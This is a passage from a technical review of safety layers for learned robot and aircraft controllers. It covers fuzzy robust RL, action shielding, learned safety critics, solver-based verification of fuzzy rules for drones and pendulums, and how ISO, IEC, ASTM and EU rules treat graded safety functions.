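Across the three algorithms and three kinds of disturbance, Fuz-RL reduced violations in 29 of 36 comparisons, left them unchanged in five and increased them in two. It increased reward in 31. Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs, but their direction is consistent.

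Fuz-RL thus seems to make these controllers more robust, but the fuzzy measure may not be the reason. The method also trains on noisy copies of each state, five at each of ten or more noise levels, and this might improve robustness with any sensible average. Wan and colleagues varied the number of levels and found that 5 to 15 worked best, but did not compare the Choquet integral with a plain average.

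With Fuz-RL, violations are still far too frequent for a safety layer. The lowest rate for any Fuz-RL version was 4%, for a quadrotor following a path with noisy sensors, and CUP without Fuz-RL had the same rate.

In a simpler simulation, a barrier filter designed for the worst disturbance kept the system strictly inside a set that covered 23.6% of the permitted states. Fuz-RL ranged more widely and earned 2.17 times the final reward of the worst-case approach, but its safety rate was 97%. That may be a good trade in a simulator, but a robot that ran a hundred times a day would fail about three times at that rate.

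### Soft and hard limits in hypersonic flight

In *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight*, Rastgoftar (2026) puts only the operating limits into the reward and enforces the physical limits separately. The simulated aircraft cruises at 35 km and 2,500 m/s.

The soft limits are 8 km in altitude, 800 m/s in speed and 5° in flight-path angle on either side of this condition. The aircraft may exceed them, but the reward then changes to encourage a return. The hard limits apply to air pressure on the structure, load, heating and speed, which must stay between Mach 4 and Mach 15. Breaking any hard limit counts as physical failure.

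Outside the box, the reward at each step is

−50 − 25d + 150 × (any reduction in d), with a further −10 if d grows,

where d is the distance from the centre of the box, measured in half-widths. Small charges for control effort are left out here. If the flight path is 7.5° too steep and everything else is on target, d is 1.5. A command that reduces d to 1.4 earns −72.5, and one that lets it grow to 1.6 earns −97.5. The penalty is graded outside the box but jumps at its edge. An altitude error of 8 km costs about 2.6 just inside the box and 75 just outside.

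For the hard limits, software prepares a table of permitted commands before training:

1. It divides the possible flight states into about 10,000 cells and considers 20 commands in each, combining five angles of attack with four throttle settings.
2. It deletes every cell in which each command would break a hard limit or lead to a deleted cell.
3. It repeats this until no more cells disappear.

Every remaining cell has at least one command that breaks no hard limit and leads to another remaining cell. The learned controller may choose only such commands, in training and in flight. The argument is the same as for Simplex, with a table of permitted commands instead of a backup controller. If any permitted commands are close to the previous one, the controller chooses among them, which makes the flight smoother. Otherwise it chooses from all the permitted commands, so smoothing never overrides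 a hard limit.

The guarantee holds for the table but may not hold for the aircraft, because the software checks only one representative state in each cell. A command that is safe in that state might break a limit elsewhere in the cell. The training procedure restarts any run that breaks a hard limit, which would be unnecessary if the table were exact. Rastgoftar leaves model uncertainty to future work.

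The only evidence is one simulated recovery, in which the aircraft started with its flight path outside the box, returned to it and stayed there without breaking a hard limit. Rastgoftar did not compare the design with any other controller, so the contribution of splitting soft and hard limits has not been measured.

### A learned score that corrects commands

In a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, Chen and Nan (2026), in *Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics*, leave the learned controller unchanged and add a second network, called a critic, to judge its commands. The critic estimates the risk of a collision and a graded cost for approaching obstacles. It learned from simulated data that deliberately included collisions. In the maze tests, the guardrail handles each command as follows:

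- **Accept** it if it does not move the robot towards the nearest obstacle, or if the estimated risk is low.
- **Correct** it slightly if the collision risk is at least 40%, or at least 30% with a high approach cost. The guardrail also tries a correction if the critic's two internal estimates differ by 30 percentage points or more.
- **Replace** it with the command of a separate recovery network if the risk is at least 50% and an obstacle is very close.

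To correct a command, the guardrail tries 64 similar ones, refines the best and accepts the result only if it lowers the estimated risk. If it doesn't, the guardrail lets the original command through, whereas a hard interlock would stop the robot.

All tests were simulations:

| Task | Runs with a collision, without / with guardrail | Task success, without / with guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 59% / 29% | 94% / 94% |
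| Large maze | 65% / 41% | 82% / 81% |
| Robot arm reaching past obstacles | 70% / 0% | 100% / 100% |
| Robot arm moving an object over a wall | 94% / 13% | 90% / 95% |

Chen and Nan's result of zero collisions warrants some caution. They count any approach within 20 mm as a collision, yet they report an average closest distance of 13 mm for the runs with the guardrail, so the two distances cannot have been measured the same way.

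A conventional method that scores commands by distance and direction, without a learned critic, reduced the collision rate to 39% in the medium maze and 50% in the large one. These reductions are about two-thirds as large as the guardrail's.

The thesis also provides a rare direct test of adding graded correction to a sharp takeover. In the large maze, the takeover alone reduced collisions from 63% to 51% of runs, correction alone to 46%, and both together to 40%. On the task with the wall, adding correction to the takeover raised collision-free runs from 108 to 130 out of 150, with the same task success. The wall result comes from a single training run, but the mazes show the same pattern over three seeds. Small early corrections thus seem to help even when a sharp response is available, although neither response has a guaranteed boundary.

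### Why a learned score inherits the weakness

The critic is also a neural network trained on a limited set of situations, so an unfamiliar scene can mislead it as well as the controller. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) warns that a learned filter may then act randomly or overconfidently and make the danger worse. The paper's system halts the robot when the filter's uncertainty stays too high. This helps only if the uncertainty estimate, which is also learned, rises in unfamiliar situations.

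Searching for a better command can make the critic's errors more harmful, because the candidate with the lowest risk score among 64 may be the one whose danger the critic underestimates most, rather than the safest.

Successful interventions can also distort the data the critic keeps learning from. Suppose 80 of 100 similar situations would end in a collision and the guardrail prevents 76 of these, so the new data contain only four collisions. If the critic's estimate doesn't account for the corrections, it will learn a risk of 4%, far below the 40% threshold, and the guardrail will stop correcting. Chen and Nan recognise this problem and compare it to a medical study in which the sickest patients receive the most treatment, so that a good treatment makes their illness look harmless. They mix older data, including collisions, into each update, which should slow the effect. They also say that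 their results are not a formal safety guarantee.

A fixed speed cap avoids these problems because it does not learn. Like the critic, it still depends on correct distances, which the simulator supplied in these tests.

### Pairing soft training with hard filters

Kushwaha and Biron recommend soft penalties in training and a hard filter in operation. They report that controllers trained with penalties alone typically violate constraints at rates of 1 to 10%, while hard filters reduce the rate to zero or nearly zero on simple simulated systems. The comparison is rough because the figures come from studies with different tasks and measures.

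There is a strong case for the hard filter because training does not bound what the controller does in any single run. There is less reason to train with soft penalties alone. Kushwaha and Biron value penalties for making learning more efficient, but they report that hard filters reduce the data needed to reach a safety target by 30 to 60%, compared with 10 to 25% for penalties.

Oh and colleagues prove that a controller can, in principle, learn without any soft penalty and eventually perform as well as the best safe controller, if it trains and operates behind the same perfect filter. This filter intervenes only at the edge of the largest possible safe set. The proof also assumes that training starts inside this set, that the machine's behaviour does not change over time, and that the learning algorithm converges. In their simulated tests, the filtered controllers had no safety violations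 during training, and their final performance matched or exceeded that of unfiltered controllers.

Real filters are rarely perfect. A barrier filter with a low γ is designed to intervene early, so the theorem does not cover it, and it may reduce performance. A soft penalty can then train the controller to need fewer interventions, but too large a penalty will keep the controller away from states the filter would have allowed.

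*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) combines a barrier filter with a matching penalty during training. In simulated navigation tests, a controller trained with the filter alone did much worse without it. Hamilton and colleagues found the same dependence in spacecraft docking. A controller trained with both the filter and the penalty let a real Unitree G1 humanoid avoid obstacles and climb stairs with no filter running. Yang and colleagues remove the filter because humanoids have little computing time to spare and imprecise estimates of their own state. The robot then relies entirely on what it has learned and loses the filter's safety guarantee.

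For a machine that can hurt someone, the hard filter should be active in training as well as in operation, with a soft penalty for commands that trigger it. The exception is training in a simulator, where Hamilton and colleagues got the most reliable results without the filter. A controller trained that way still needs the filter in operation.

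## Proving properties of fuzzy controllers for drones and aircraft

A safety layer has to work in every situation the machine may meet, so successful tests are only weak evidence that it does. If a fuzzy layer has fixed rules, engineers can often get stronger evidence with a solver, a program that can check a statement such as "the speed limit never exceeds 1 m/s within 1.5 m of a person" for every possible sensor reading. The proof covers only the layer's outputs. Proving how the machine then moves is harder and has to be done separately.

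### From rules to formulas

The two-rule speed limit from the first section, in its Takagi-Sugeno form, shows how the check works. Its membership functions consist of straight lines, so the distance d splits into three regions, and the limit follows one simple formula in each:

- **Up to 0.5 m:** 0.2 m/s
- **From 0.5 to 2.5 m:** 0.65d − 0.125
- **Beyond 2.5 m:** 1.5 m/s

To prove the statement above, the solver searches for a counterexample, a distance of at most 1.5 m at which the limit is above 1 m/s. The first region has none, because 0.2 m/s is below 1 m/s. In the second, the limit exceeds 1 m/s only beyond 1.73 m. The third region starts beyond 1.5 m. The statement is therefore true for every distance, including those a test would skip.

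It is more useful to prove that the robot can always stop. With brakes that decelerate it at 1 m/s², a robot at speed v needs v²/2 metres, so the limit is safe in front of a stationary obstacle if

limit² ≤ 2d.

Here the solver finds the flaw noted earlier, that the limit never falls below 0.2 m/s. At that speed the robot needs 2 cm to stop, so it cannot stop in time from 1 cm away. Setting the limit to zero within 2 cm of the obstacle fixes this. If the layer also brakes fully and without delay whenever the robot exceeds its limit, a robot that starts within the limit never hits the obstacle.

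Some bounds can be proved without a search. The output is a weighted average of the rule conclusions, so it always lies between the lowest and highest of them, here 0.2 and 1.5 m/s. Henry, Dogga and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life*, use this fact to bound every internal signal of a fuzzy system that estimates how many more flights a jet engine can make. They designed the system to suit formal proof but did not run a solver on it.

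### What makes the search harder

In *Fuzzy Logic Controller Stability Analysis Using a Satisfiability Modulo Theories Approach*, Arnett, Cook and colleagues list conditions that keep the formulas simple. Each input category is a triangle that ends where its neighbours peak, "and" multiplies degrees of membership, and the output is a weighted average. At most two categories per input then apply to any reading, and their degrees sum to 1, so the formula for each region between neighbouring peaks contains only sums and products. Their controller has two inputs with seven categories each, which gives 6 × 6 = 36 regions.

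The centroid method adds a division. With h for the degree of "close", the Mamdani version of the two-rule limit is

(1.5 + 0.4h − 1.7h²) / (1 + 2h − 2h²).

A solver can still handle the division by multiplying both sides of an inequality by the denominator, which is always positive here. But the polynomials grow with each rule that applies, and overlapping output shapes split the regions further. Bell-shaped membership functions are harder to handle because they contain exponentials. Z3, the Microsoft solver that Arnett and colleagues used, cannot handle exponentials or sines, so they had to replace a sine in their model of the machine with a polynomial accurate to a ten-billionth over the range they needed.

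The work of proving a controller's properties grows fastest when inputs are added. With seven categories per input, a full rule base has 49 rules for two inputs, 2,401 for four and 117,649 for six. Weinschenk calls this growth "rule explosion" in *Complexity reduction in fuzzy inference systems*.

A fuzzy tree avoids most of this growth by feeding the outputs of small rule bases into others. The jet engine system reads 13 sensors. With three categories for each, a single rule base would need 1,594,323 rules, whereas the tree has 411. The tree is less flexible, however, because it cannot represent every combination of inputs separately. A proof about its final output also has to follow the readings through several formulas in a row.

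### Pushing the right way is easier to prove than stability

Arnett and colleagues tried two proofs on a simulated pendulum that a motor has to balance upright. The first concerned only the controller: whenever the pendulum leans to one side and is moving further that way, the motor must push it back. Z3 found no exception in any of the 36 regions. To confirm that the check could fail, the researchers then planted a bad rule, and Z3 identified the region where it applied.

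The second proof concerned the pendulum's motion. The usual method, due to Lyapunov, is to propose an energy-like function of the pendulum's angle and speed and show that it never increases. In simulation the function never increased, and the pendulum always came to rest upright. But Z3 found values in eight regions where the function does increase. The researchers ran 5,000 more simulations in those regions, and all of them suggested stability, but the proof remained inconclusive.

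Fuzzy logic was not to blame, since the same thing happened with the ordinary linear controller they used for comparison. That controller is in fact stable. With θ for the angle and ω for its rate of change, the function

½ω² + 169.5θ² − 14.7(1 − cos θ)

changes at a rate of −22.8ω², which is never positive. The researchers had chosen a slightly different function. For the fuzzy controller, somebody would have to find a function that works in all 36 regions at once, and there may not be a simple one.

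### Two roles in drone traffic

Cook, Arnett and Cohen (2017), in *A Fuzzy Logic Approach for Separation Assurance and Collision Avoidance*, applied the same tools to small drones in simulated airspace over central Ohio. They divided the job between two systems:

- **Separation assurance** runs on the ground. When two drones are within 740 m and will probably pass within 185 m of each other in the next two minutes, it gives one of them a new course.
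- **Collision avoidance** runs on each drone, without communication. It takes over when the two are less than 185 m apart, still converging and within sensor range. Drones that come within 60 m count as having collided. At the highest closing speed, this leaves about two seconds.

A crisp decision table first chooses between going in front of the other drone, going behind it, turning left and turning right. The left and right turns have a fixed rate. For going in front or behind, a fuzzy controller uses the distance, the closing speed and the angle between the two headings to calculate how sharply to turn.

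Cook and colleagues proved two sets of properties. For the decision table, they showed that two drones that can see each other always choose compatible actions, so if one goes in front, the other goes behind. An early version failed this check. When the drones met head-on with an offset of five million-billionths of a degree, one turned left and the other right, which put them on the same side. The designers had left a boundary value out of a range. Their simulated encounters varied the heading in half-degree steps and would almost certainly have missed the error.

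For the fuzzy controllers, they proved that the drone always turns in the correct direction. The formula is simple enough to check by hand. Let r be the angle between the headings as a fraction of a full circle, so that 0.5 is head-on. Let p be the closeness multiplied by the closing speed, both scaled from 0 to 1. For r below 0.5, the controller that goes in front commands a turn of

½ × [1 + p(1 − 4r)].

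Since p is at most 1 and 1 − 4r is always above −1, the result is always positive, so the drone never turns the wrong way.

The proof does not cover how sharply the drone turns, and the formula has a serious flaw there. In a nearly head-on encounter, at r = 0.49, the term in p is negative, so the turn gets weaker as the danger grows. At the highest closing speed, the command falls from 79% of the maximum turn rate at 185 m to 28% at 60 m. These figures include a factor of 1.58 that Cook and colleagues added because the turns were too weak, especially head-on. The factor strengthens every turn but does not reverse the trend. A solver could have found the flaw by checking whether a closer drone ever leads to a gentler turn.

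### What the drone study only simulated

The researchers simulated 14,400 encounters between pairs of drones with perfect sensors, but did not prove that the drones stay apart. The collision avoidance system prevented every collision in the simulations, and the closest approach was 60.8 m, less than a metre above the threshold.

They then simulated whole fleets on missions such as deliveries and road surveillance. With separation assurance switched off, two collisions occurred in 25,116 flight hours, both between drones flying almost side by side. Each drone turned away correctly, but this put the other outside its forward field of view. Neither kept a record of the other's position, so the navigation system took over and turned each drone back more sharply than it had turned away. The cycle repeated until the drones were within 60 m of each other. The avoidance system followed its proven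 rules throughout. A latch like the F-16's, which holds the manoeuvre until the danger is over, might have prevented both collisions.

With separation assurance switched on, there were no collisions in 9,277 hours. This is weak evidence for Cook and colleagues' conclusion that the layer improved safety. At the earlier rate, the expected number of collisions in that time would be 0.74, and the chance of having none would be almost 50%. The rate at which drones came within 185 m of each other rose slightly, from 0.33 to 0.39 per flight hour.

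The proofs also cover only pairs of drones. When a drone has to avoid several others, the system calculates a turn for each and averages the turns. If one calls for a left turn and another for an equal right turn, the drone flies straight on, just as the cart hit the pillar because its controller averaged left and right.

### From the output to the motion

A proof about a vehicle's motion requires a model of the vehicle and its surroundings as well as the controller's fuzzy rules. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, describes the general requirement that, from every starting state in a given set, the controller must produce only movements that meet the specification. More complex specifications usually require stronger assumptions about the surroundings and are harder to check for large systems.

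*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) lists formal verifications of ACAS X, the next-generation collision avoidance system for aircraft. These verifications use hybrid models, which combine continuous motion with discrete decisions.

A proof about a controller's output is much easier to extend to the vehicle's motion when the output is a speed cap than when it is a turn command. For the robot in front of a stationary obstacle, the inequality limit² ≤ 2d already accounts for the braking distance, so proving that the output satisfies it also proves that the robot can stop in time, provided the brakes and the distance reading are as good as assumed. No equally simple inequality covers two drones that both turn.

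The software must also match the formulas. *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025) applied a model checker directly to a drone's program code. The check restricted sensor inputs to a plausible range, so the result does not cover a faulty sensor that reports a value outside that range.

### When the learned controller changes

As with Simplex, a proof about a fuzzy cap can remain valid after any update to the learned controller if no command can bypass the cap and the vehicle has a verified fallback. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) also requires that the safety layer not rely on the learned controller to decide which commands are safe.

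A layer that instead tests proposals one at a time can eventually let an unsafe one through if the learned controller keeps submitting them. If each unsafe proposal has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 40% after ten proposals and 92% after fifty. A fuzzy speed cap avoids this because it permits every speed up to the limit and none above it, however many proposals the controller submits. But if a designer adds the network's own confidence as an input to the fuzzy rules, the cap is no longer independent of the controller.

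*SAGE-LLM* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a "fuzzy" barrier function to check instructions from a language model that flies a simulated drone. It turns each instruction into a cone of possible directions, perhaps 10° to either side for precise tracking and 60° for an emergency manoeuvre. The check then uses the worst direction in the cone, so it is an ordinary worst-case calculation with no membership functions or fuzzy rule base. If an instruction fails, a second controller takes over. A language model drives that controller too, so the system lacks the trusted backup that Simplex depends on.

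### Verifying a fuzzy system after training

A genetic algorithm can tune a fuzzy tree by scoring many candidate trees, then combining and mutating the best. In *Formal verification of Fuzzy-based XAI for Strategic Combat Game* (2023), Ernest, Arnett and Phillips trained such a tree over 9,000 short battles in the video game StarCraft 2 and checked it against four rules of conduct.

The trained tree broke three of the four safety rules. One required a very low healing priority, below 0.25, for an almost unhurt soldier who was not under attack, but the solver found a case where the priority was 0.3. The researchers corrected the responsible fuzzy rule by hand and repeated the proof, then fixed the other two violations in a similar way. Training had rewarded success in battle, which did not guarantee that the tree would follow separate safety rules.

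The strictest rule forbade a tank to fire if the blast would hit any friendly soldier. The corrected tank followed this rule, and its side lost the test battle. The proofs covered the controller's decisions but not the course of the game. All three researchers work for Thales, which sells the software they used. Research Outreach describes a similar project in which a trained fuzzy tree uses five distance sensors to steer a drone through a safety corridor.

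### Fuzzy clearances for an aircraft taking off

In *Optimal Take-off under Fuzzy Clearances* (2026), Henry, Tsai and Cohen of the University of Cincinnati use fuzzy rules to decide how much room an uncrewed aircraft should leave around obstacles. The rules pass their results to an optimiser, which plans the path.

The design has three sets of Takagi-Sugeno rules:

1. The first sets the clearance radius. Any other aircraft gets 5,556 m, the three nautical miles that air traffic rules require. A flock of birds gets 2.5 times its size plus 100, 200 or 300 m, depending on whether it counts as small, medium or large.
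2. The second calculates urgency from the obstacle's distance and closing speed.
3. The third combines radius and urgency to decide whether the optimiser should plan a new path. This is meant to avoid needless recalculation, since each plan takes two to three seconds.

The study assumes a perfect radar. With a real one, the first set of rules could set a dangerously small radius. If an object 1 m across scored half "aircraft" and half "bird", the radius would be the average of 5,556 m and about 100 m, or about 2,800 m. That is half the required distance if the object is an aircraft. Using the larger radius in doubtful cases would avoid this.

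The optimiser minimises flight time plus a penalty for entering a clearance zone. The researchers made this constraint soft because a growing zone could suddenly reach the aircraft, and a hard constraint would then leave the optimiser with no valid path. The penalty works like the slack variables in safety filters, which also allow a constraint to be broken but penalise the violation.

In the experiments, that penalty was always zero, so the optimiser effectively ignored the obstacles. The planned path stayed the same even when the researchers moved them. They suspect an incompatibility between the latest versions of two software packages, FALCON and IPOPT, but they had not yet tried older versions, so the error could still be in their own set-up.

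The failure raised no alarm because zero is also the correct penalty for a path that avoids every obstacle. The software returned a smooth, feasible path in the usual time. A software fault can also remove a hard constraint, but a missing soft constraint is easier to overlook. Even a working optimiser may return a path that violates a soft constraint, so getting a path back does not show whether the constraint was active.

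Two simple checks would catch the fault. Before the flight, engineers can place an obstacle directly on the planned path. If neither the path nor the penalty changes, the constraint is not working. Arnett and colleagues used the same idea when they planted a bad rule. During the flight, a separate program can measure the smallest distance between each new path and each obstacle and compare it with the required radius. If a path passes 400 m from a flock that requires 450 m of clearance, the program rejects it, whatever penalty the optimiser reports. The aircraft then needs a safe alternative, such as the stored plan in Black-Box Simplex.

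The fuzzy rules need checking as well. The researchers found that in the third set, greater urgency or a larger radius can sometimes make replanning less likely. The rules for urgency also look doubtful, because each rule for a medium distance, taken alone, assigns more urgency to an obstacle that is farther away. A solver could search the complete rule base for pairs of situations in which the more dangerous one gets the weaker response.

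### Who chooses the membership functions

A solver can prove that the limit stays below 1 m/s within 1.5 m, but it cannot say whether 1.5 m is the right distance. Someone has to choose the edges of "close" and "far", and the studies relied on very different evidence:

- Henry, Tsai and Cohen took the clearance for aircraft from regulations but had not yet optimised their membership functions. They offer them as a starting point for a genetic algorithm.
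- Cook and colleagues chose the time margins in their ground system, 30 and 45 seconds, after trying a handful of designs.
- Ernest, Arnett and Phillips let the score in a game decide.
- The jet engine study took its damage thresholds from the simulated histories of engines that all ran until they failed. The researchers warn that real fleets are different, because most engines leave service or get repaired first.

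None of these is enough alone for a safety layer. Designers should set the edges from measured braking distances, delays and sensor errors. Expert judgement or automatic tuning should then choose only among values that meet the safety condition.

Retuning voids a proof because the proof applies only to particular numbers. Suppose an operator finds the robot too slow and moves the point where "far" is fully true from 2.5 m to 1.5 m. The wording of both rules stays the same, but the limit now passes 1 m/s at 1.12 m, so the statement the solver proved no longer holds.

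The designer can plan for this by proving the statement for a range of settings. In the example, it holds as long as that point is at 2.125 m or beyond, so the operator can safely adjust it within that range. Some changes also leave certain proofs valid. Multiplying every turn by 1.58 cannot change its direction, so the drones' direction proof still held, though a proof about the size of the turn would not have. Any other change requires running the solver again, and the machine should not start with settings that have not passed.

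Automatic tuning needs a similar barrier. The jet engine researchers trained the lower levels of their tree first and then froze them, so that later training for accuracy could not change what those levels meant. In one comparison, this raised the average error to 8.1 flights, from 6.8 when later training could adjust one of these levels. A safety layer can use the same arrangement, letting tuning change how comfortably the machine slows down but not the numbers used in the proof.

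## What machinery and vehicle safety standards ask of a safety function

A solver can show that a fuzzy rule base gives acceptable outputs, but the rules depend on sensors, computers and brakes that sometimes fail. Safety standards for machines and vehicles cover both the design and the hardware. They do not rule out a graded safety layer, but they require a specification against which it can pass or fail a test. A fuzzy rule base does not include such a specification.

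### Hazard, safe state and failure rate

Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on a control system working correctly. IEC 61508 is the general standard, and ISO 13849-1 applies to machinery. Under both, engineers specify a safety function by defining a hazard, such as an arm striking a person, and a safe state, such as standstill. They then assess the risk and set a limit on how often the function may fail dangerously, that is, not work when needed.

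ISO 13849-1 expresses this target as a performance level, from a (the lowest) to e. At level d, the average probability of a dangerous failure must be below one in a million per hour. A robot running day and night takes 114 years to reach a million hours, so level d permits an average of almost nine dangerous failures a year among a thousand such robots. A failure injures someone only if they are in the way at the time.

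Tests alone can hardly prove such a rate. To show with 95% confidence that failures are rarer than one per million hours, engineers would need about three million hours of testing without a failure. For relays and processors, they instead calculate the rate from data on component failures. No comparable data exist for a neural network's mistakes, which is a good reason to keep the rated safety function separate from the network.

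The calculated failure rate covers random faults, such as a relay contact that welds shut. It does not cover a badly chosen rule, which gives the same wrong answer on every machine. The standards address such design errors through requirements for specification, review and testing. A fuzzy calculation on rated hardware can therefore have the same calculated failure rate as a simple threshold, but the robot arm's fuzzy stop line would be too short even on perfect hardware.

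For cars, ISO 26262 uses a similar approach based on hazards, safe states and failure targets. UN Regulation 157 instead specifies which crashes the whole vehicle must avoid.

### Testing a threshold and testing a ramp

A threshold is easy to test. If the cart from the earlier example must brake fully once its distance reading falls to 81 cm, a tester can drive it until the reading reaches 81 cm and check whether it stops in time.

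A dangerous fault is harder to define for a ramp. Suppose the graded cap allows 0.6 m/s at a reading of 50 cm and the cart is moving at 0.7 m/s. The excess speed could be a dangerous fault or ordinary motor lag. The ramp's formula is not enough to determine which, because the designer may have chosen its shape for comfort.

The specification therefore needs a separate limit curve, which gives the highest speed from which the cart can still stop. Suppose the sensor may read 10 cm too far and the brakes take 0.05 seconds to come on. During this delay, a broken learned controller may accelerate the cart at 4 m/s². At speed v, the cart can stop before the line if the reading is at least

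0.11 + 0.1v + v²/8 metres.

The last term is the braking distance at speed v, and the other two cover the sensor error and the delay.

The specification also needs a tolerance, since no monitor measures speed perfectly. Here the monitor must apply the full brakes when the speed is above the curve and must not apply them when it is more than 0.1 m/s below. Within that 0.1 m/s band, either result passes. The table shows this for a graded cap that falls from 2 m/s at 1.2 m to zero at 0.2 m.

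| Distance reading | Graded cap | Monitor must not brake below | Monitor must brake above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 m | 1.2 m/s | 1.88 m/s | 1.98 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0.6 m/s | 1.31 m/s | 1.41 m/s |
| 0.3 m | 0.2 m/s | 0.80 m/s | 0.90 m/s |
| 0.2 m | 0 | 0.44 m/s | 0.54 m/s |

Each row is now a threshold test, and a solver can check the formula between the rows. The cart at 0.7 m/s passes easily. No pass criterion includes the graded cap, so engineers can reshape it, with fuzzy rules or otherwise, as long as it stays below the values in the third column.

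In *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, Slagel, White and colleagues apply the same idea to a drone that follows another. A trusted controller brakes the follower when the gap falls to a limit, and the team uses a theorem prover to verify that the two drones always stay more than a set distance apart. The proof holds only if the time between runtime checks is no longer than the follower needs to brake from its highest speed to its lowest.

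Their assumptions imply a limit of at least

D + cτ + c²/2A,

where c is the largest speed difference, τ the time between checks and A the braking. With c = 10 m/s, A = 2 m/s² and one second between checks, this is D plus 35 m. The formula printed in the paper gives D plus only 24 m, and its limit shrinks as the checks become rarer. This is probably a misprint, but it shows that a limit curve needs its own checks. One of them should be that a longer delay never shortens the required distance.

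### Monitored speed in ISO 10218

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. According to RoboticsTomorrow's *Updated ISO 10218* (2025), the new edition includes the requirements for collaborative robots that were previously published separately as ISO/TS 15066. IBF Solutions reports that these requirements are in Part 2, which covers complete robot applications, and that the permitted kinds of collaboration include speed and separation monitoring and power and force limiting.

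Under the new edition, a monitored speed limit clearly counts as a safety function. SICK's *More safety for humans and machines* lists safe speed monitoring as an example, alongside the emergency stop. Each safety function now gets a performance level based on its own risk, whereas the previous edition often required level d for all of them. For the weakest robots, IBF Solutions expects level b to be usual, which allows up to ten times the failure rate of level d.

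The old edition of ISO 10218 required a category 3 hardware design, in which no single fault may disable the safety function, so engineers typically used two channels. KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* explains that category 3 is no longer mandatory if the failure rate is low enough. This could make a rated speed monitor cheaper, but choosing the limit curve would be no easier.

IDEC lists a mandatory annex on the performance of safety functions and an informative annex on the information they require. For a graded function, that information would reasonably include the limit curve, its tolerance and the response time.

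Part 2 excludes applications that the public or non-working adults can access (ISO, 2025), so the maker of a home robot cannot simply rely on it.

### A fuzzy programming standard without safety functions

Fuzzy control has its own international standard, IEC 61131-7, *Programmable controllers* (IEC, 2000), which defines a language for writing fuzzy rules on industrial controllers. A catalogue entry lists this first edition as current.

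The standard is meant to give manufacturers and users common terms and let them move programs between systems. It covers membership functions, rules, defuzzification and examples such as a container crane, but has no clause on safety functions. A program that complies with it has the right format, but compliance doesn't establish that a machine running the program is safe. A separate standard, IEC 61131-6, covers functional safety for these controllers.

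IEC's *Programmable Controllers* (1997), a committee draft, lets a program change the corner points of a membership function while the machine is running, and warns that the points may then be out of order. The final standard also includes an example of variable membership functions. Any such change can invalidate a proof about the rules, so a safety layer should use constant corner points or reject values outside a range that the engineers have proved safe.

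### Learned safety components in EU law

The EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027, according to BAuA's *The new European Machinery Regulation*. A third party must assess whether products in six categories comply. One category, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to provide safety functions.

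A fuzzy rule base that engineers write by hand and leave fixed uses no machine learning, so on a plain reading it falls outside this category. The category does cover a rule base that keeps learning new membership functions during operation. It is harder to say whether it covers one that engineers tuned with machine learning before sale and then froze.

Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, notes that the regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". It argues that frozen models are covered too, because their behaviour was learned and can be hard to predict. A narrower reading excludes them because they no longer evolve. Intertek sells assessments, so it benefits from the wider reading, but a manufacturer would be unwise to assume that an authority will choose the narrower one.

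Intertek's argument from unpredictability is weaker for a small fuzzy rule base, because a solver can check the rules for every input. But the category depends on the method, not on how easy the result is to check. A manufacturer could reduce the uncertainty by using learning to tune only the comfort layer and writing the rated limit curve by hand.

A safety function that uses hand-written rules may still include a learned component if a neural network supplies the distance reading. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) gives a vision system that detects people as an example of AI that affects a machine's safety. If the rated stop depends on such a system, the learned component is part of the safety function, even if hand-written rules process its output.

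In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* changed how the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply to machinery. The European Commission now has to write them into the Machinery Regulation, rather than having them apply directly alongside it, with a target date of 2 August 2028. Until then, manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act to show compliance (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*).

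Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, criticise this gap, arguing that standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee. They imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person, so the emergency brake never engages, and no record shows whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. EUROGIP notes that the Machinery Regulation's essential safety requirements apply in full in the meantime. These requirements would cover the braking failure more clearly than the lack of a record.

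### One source of commands at a time

For drones, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) describes an arrangement much like Simplex, in which a monitor watches a "complex function" and switches to a recovery function when necessary. The practice mentions fuzzy logic, along with artificial intelligence, as a reason a function may lack the usual assurance. But it defines a complex function by how engineers developed it, so a fuzzy layer that has gone through the accepted aerospace process is not a complex function merely because it is fuzzy.

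The practice sets two boundaries. Crossing the outer one means the system has failed, so the monitor must act at an inner threshold that leaves enough time for recovery. Either boundary may vary during operation, which would allow a graded limit. ASTM warns that moving boundaries can be imprecise and may need an extra margin.

Blended commands fit the practice much less well, because it requires exactly one source of output at all times, either the complex function or a recovery function, and a weighted average combines both. A designer could do the averaging inside the complex function, but the monitor would then have to treat the result as untrusted, like any other command from that function.

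A graded cap can meet the requirement because its output is always either the commanded speed or the permitted speed. The two speeds are equal at the moment of switching, which also helps meet ASTM's requirement to prevent harmful jumps. For a hard stop, engineers have to deal with such jumps separately. The ASTM practice recommends preventing rapid switching and requires engineers to account for every delay from the sensor to the end of the recovery.

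Following the practice does not certify a drone, but one of its stated aims is to let manufacturers upgrade the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval. This suits learned controllers, which may improve several times a year.

### A graded layer inside a rated stop

Designers usually place a graded layer with no safety rating inside a rated hard stop. The graded layer slows the machine early to avoid needless stops. If it fails, the rated layer still stops the machine in time.

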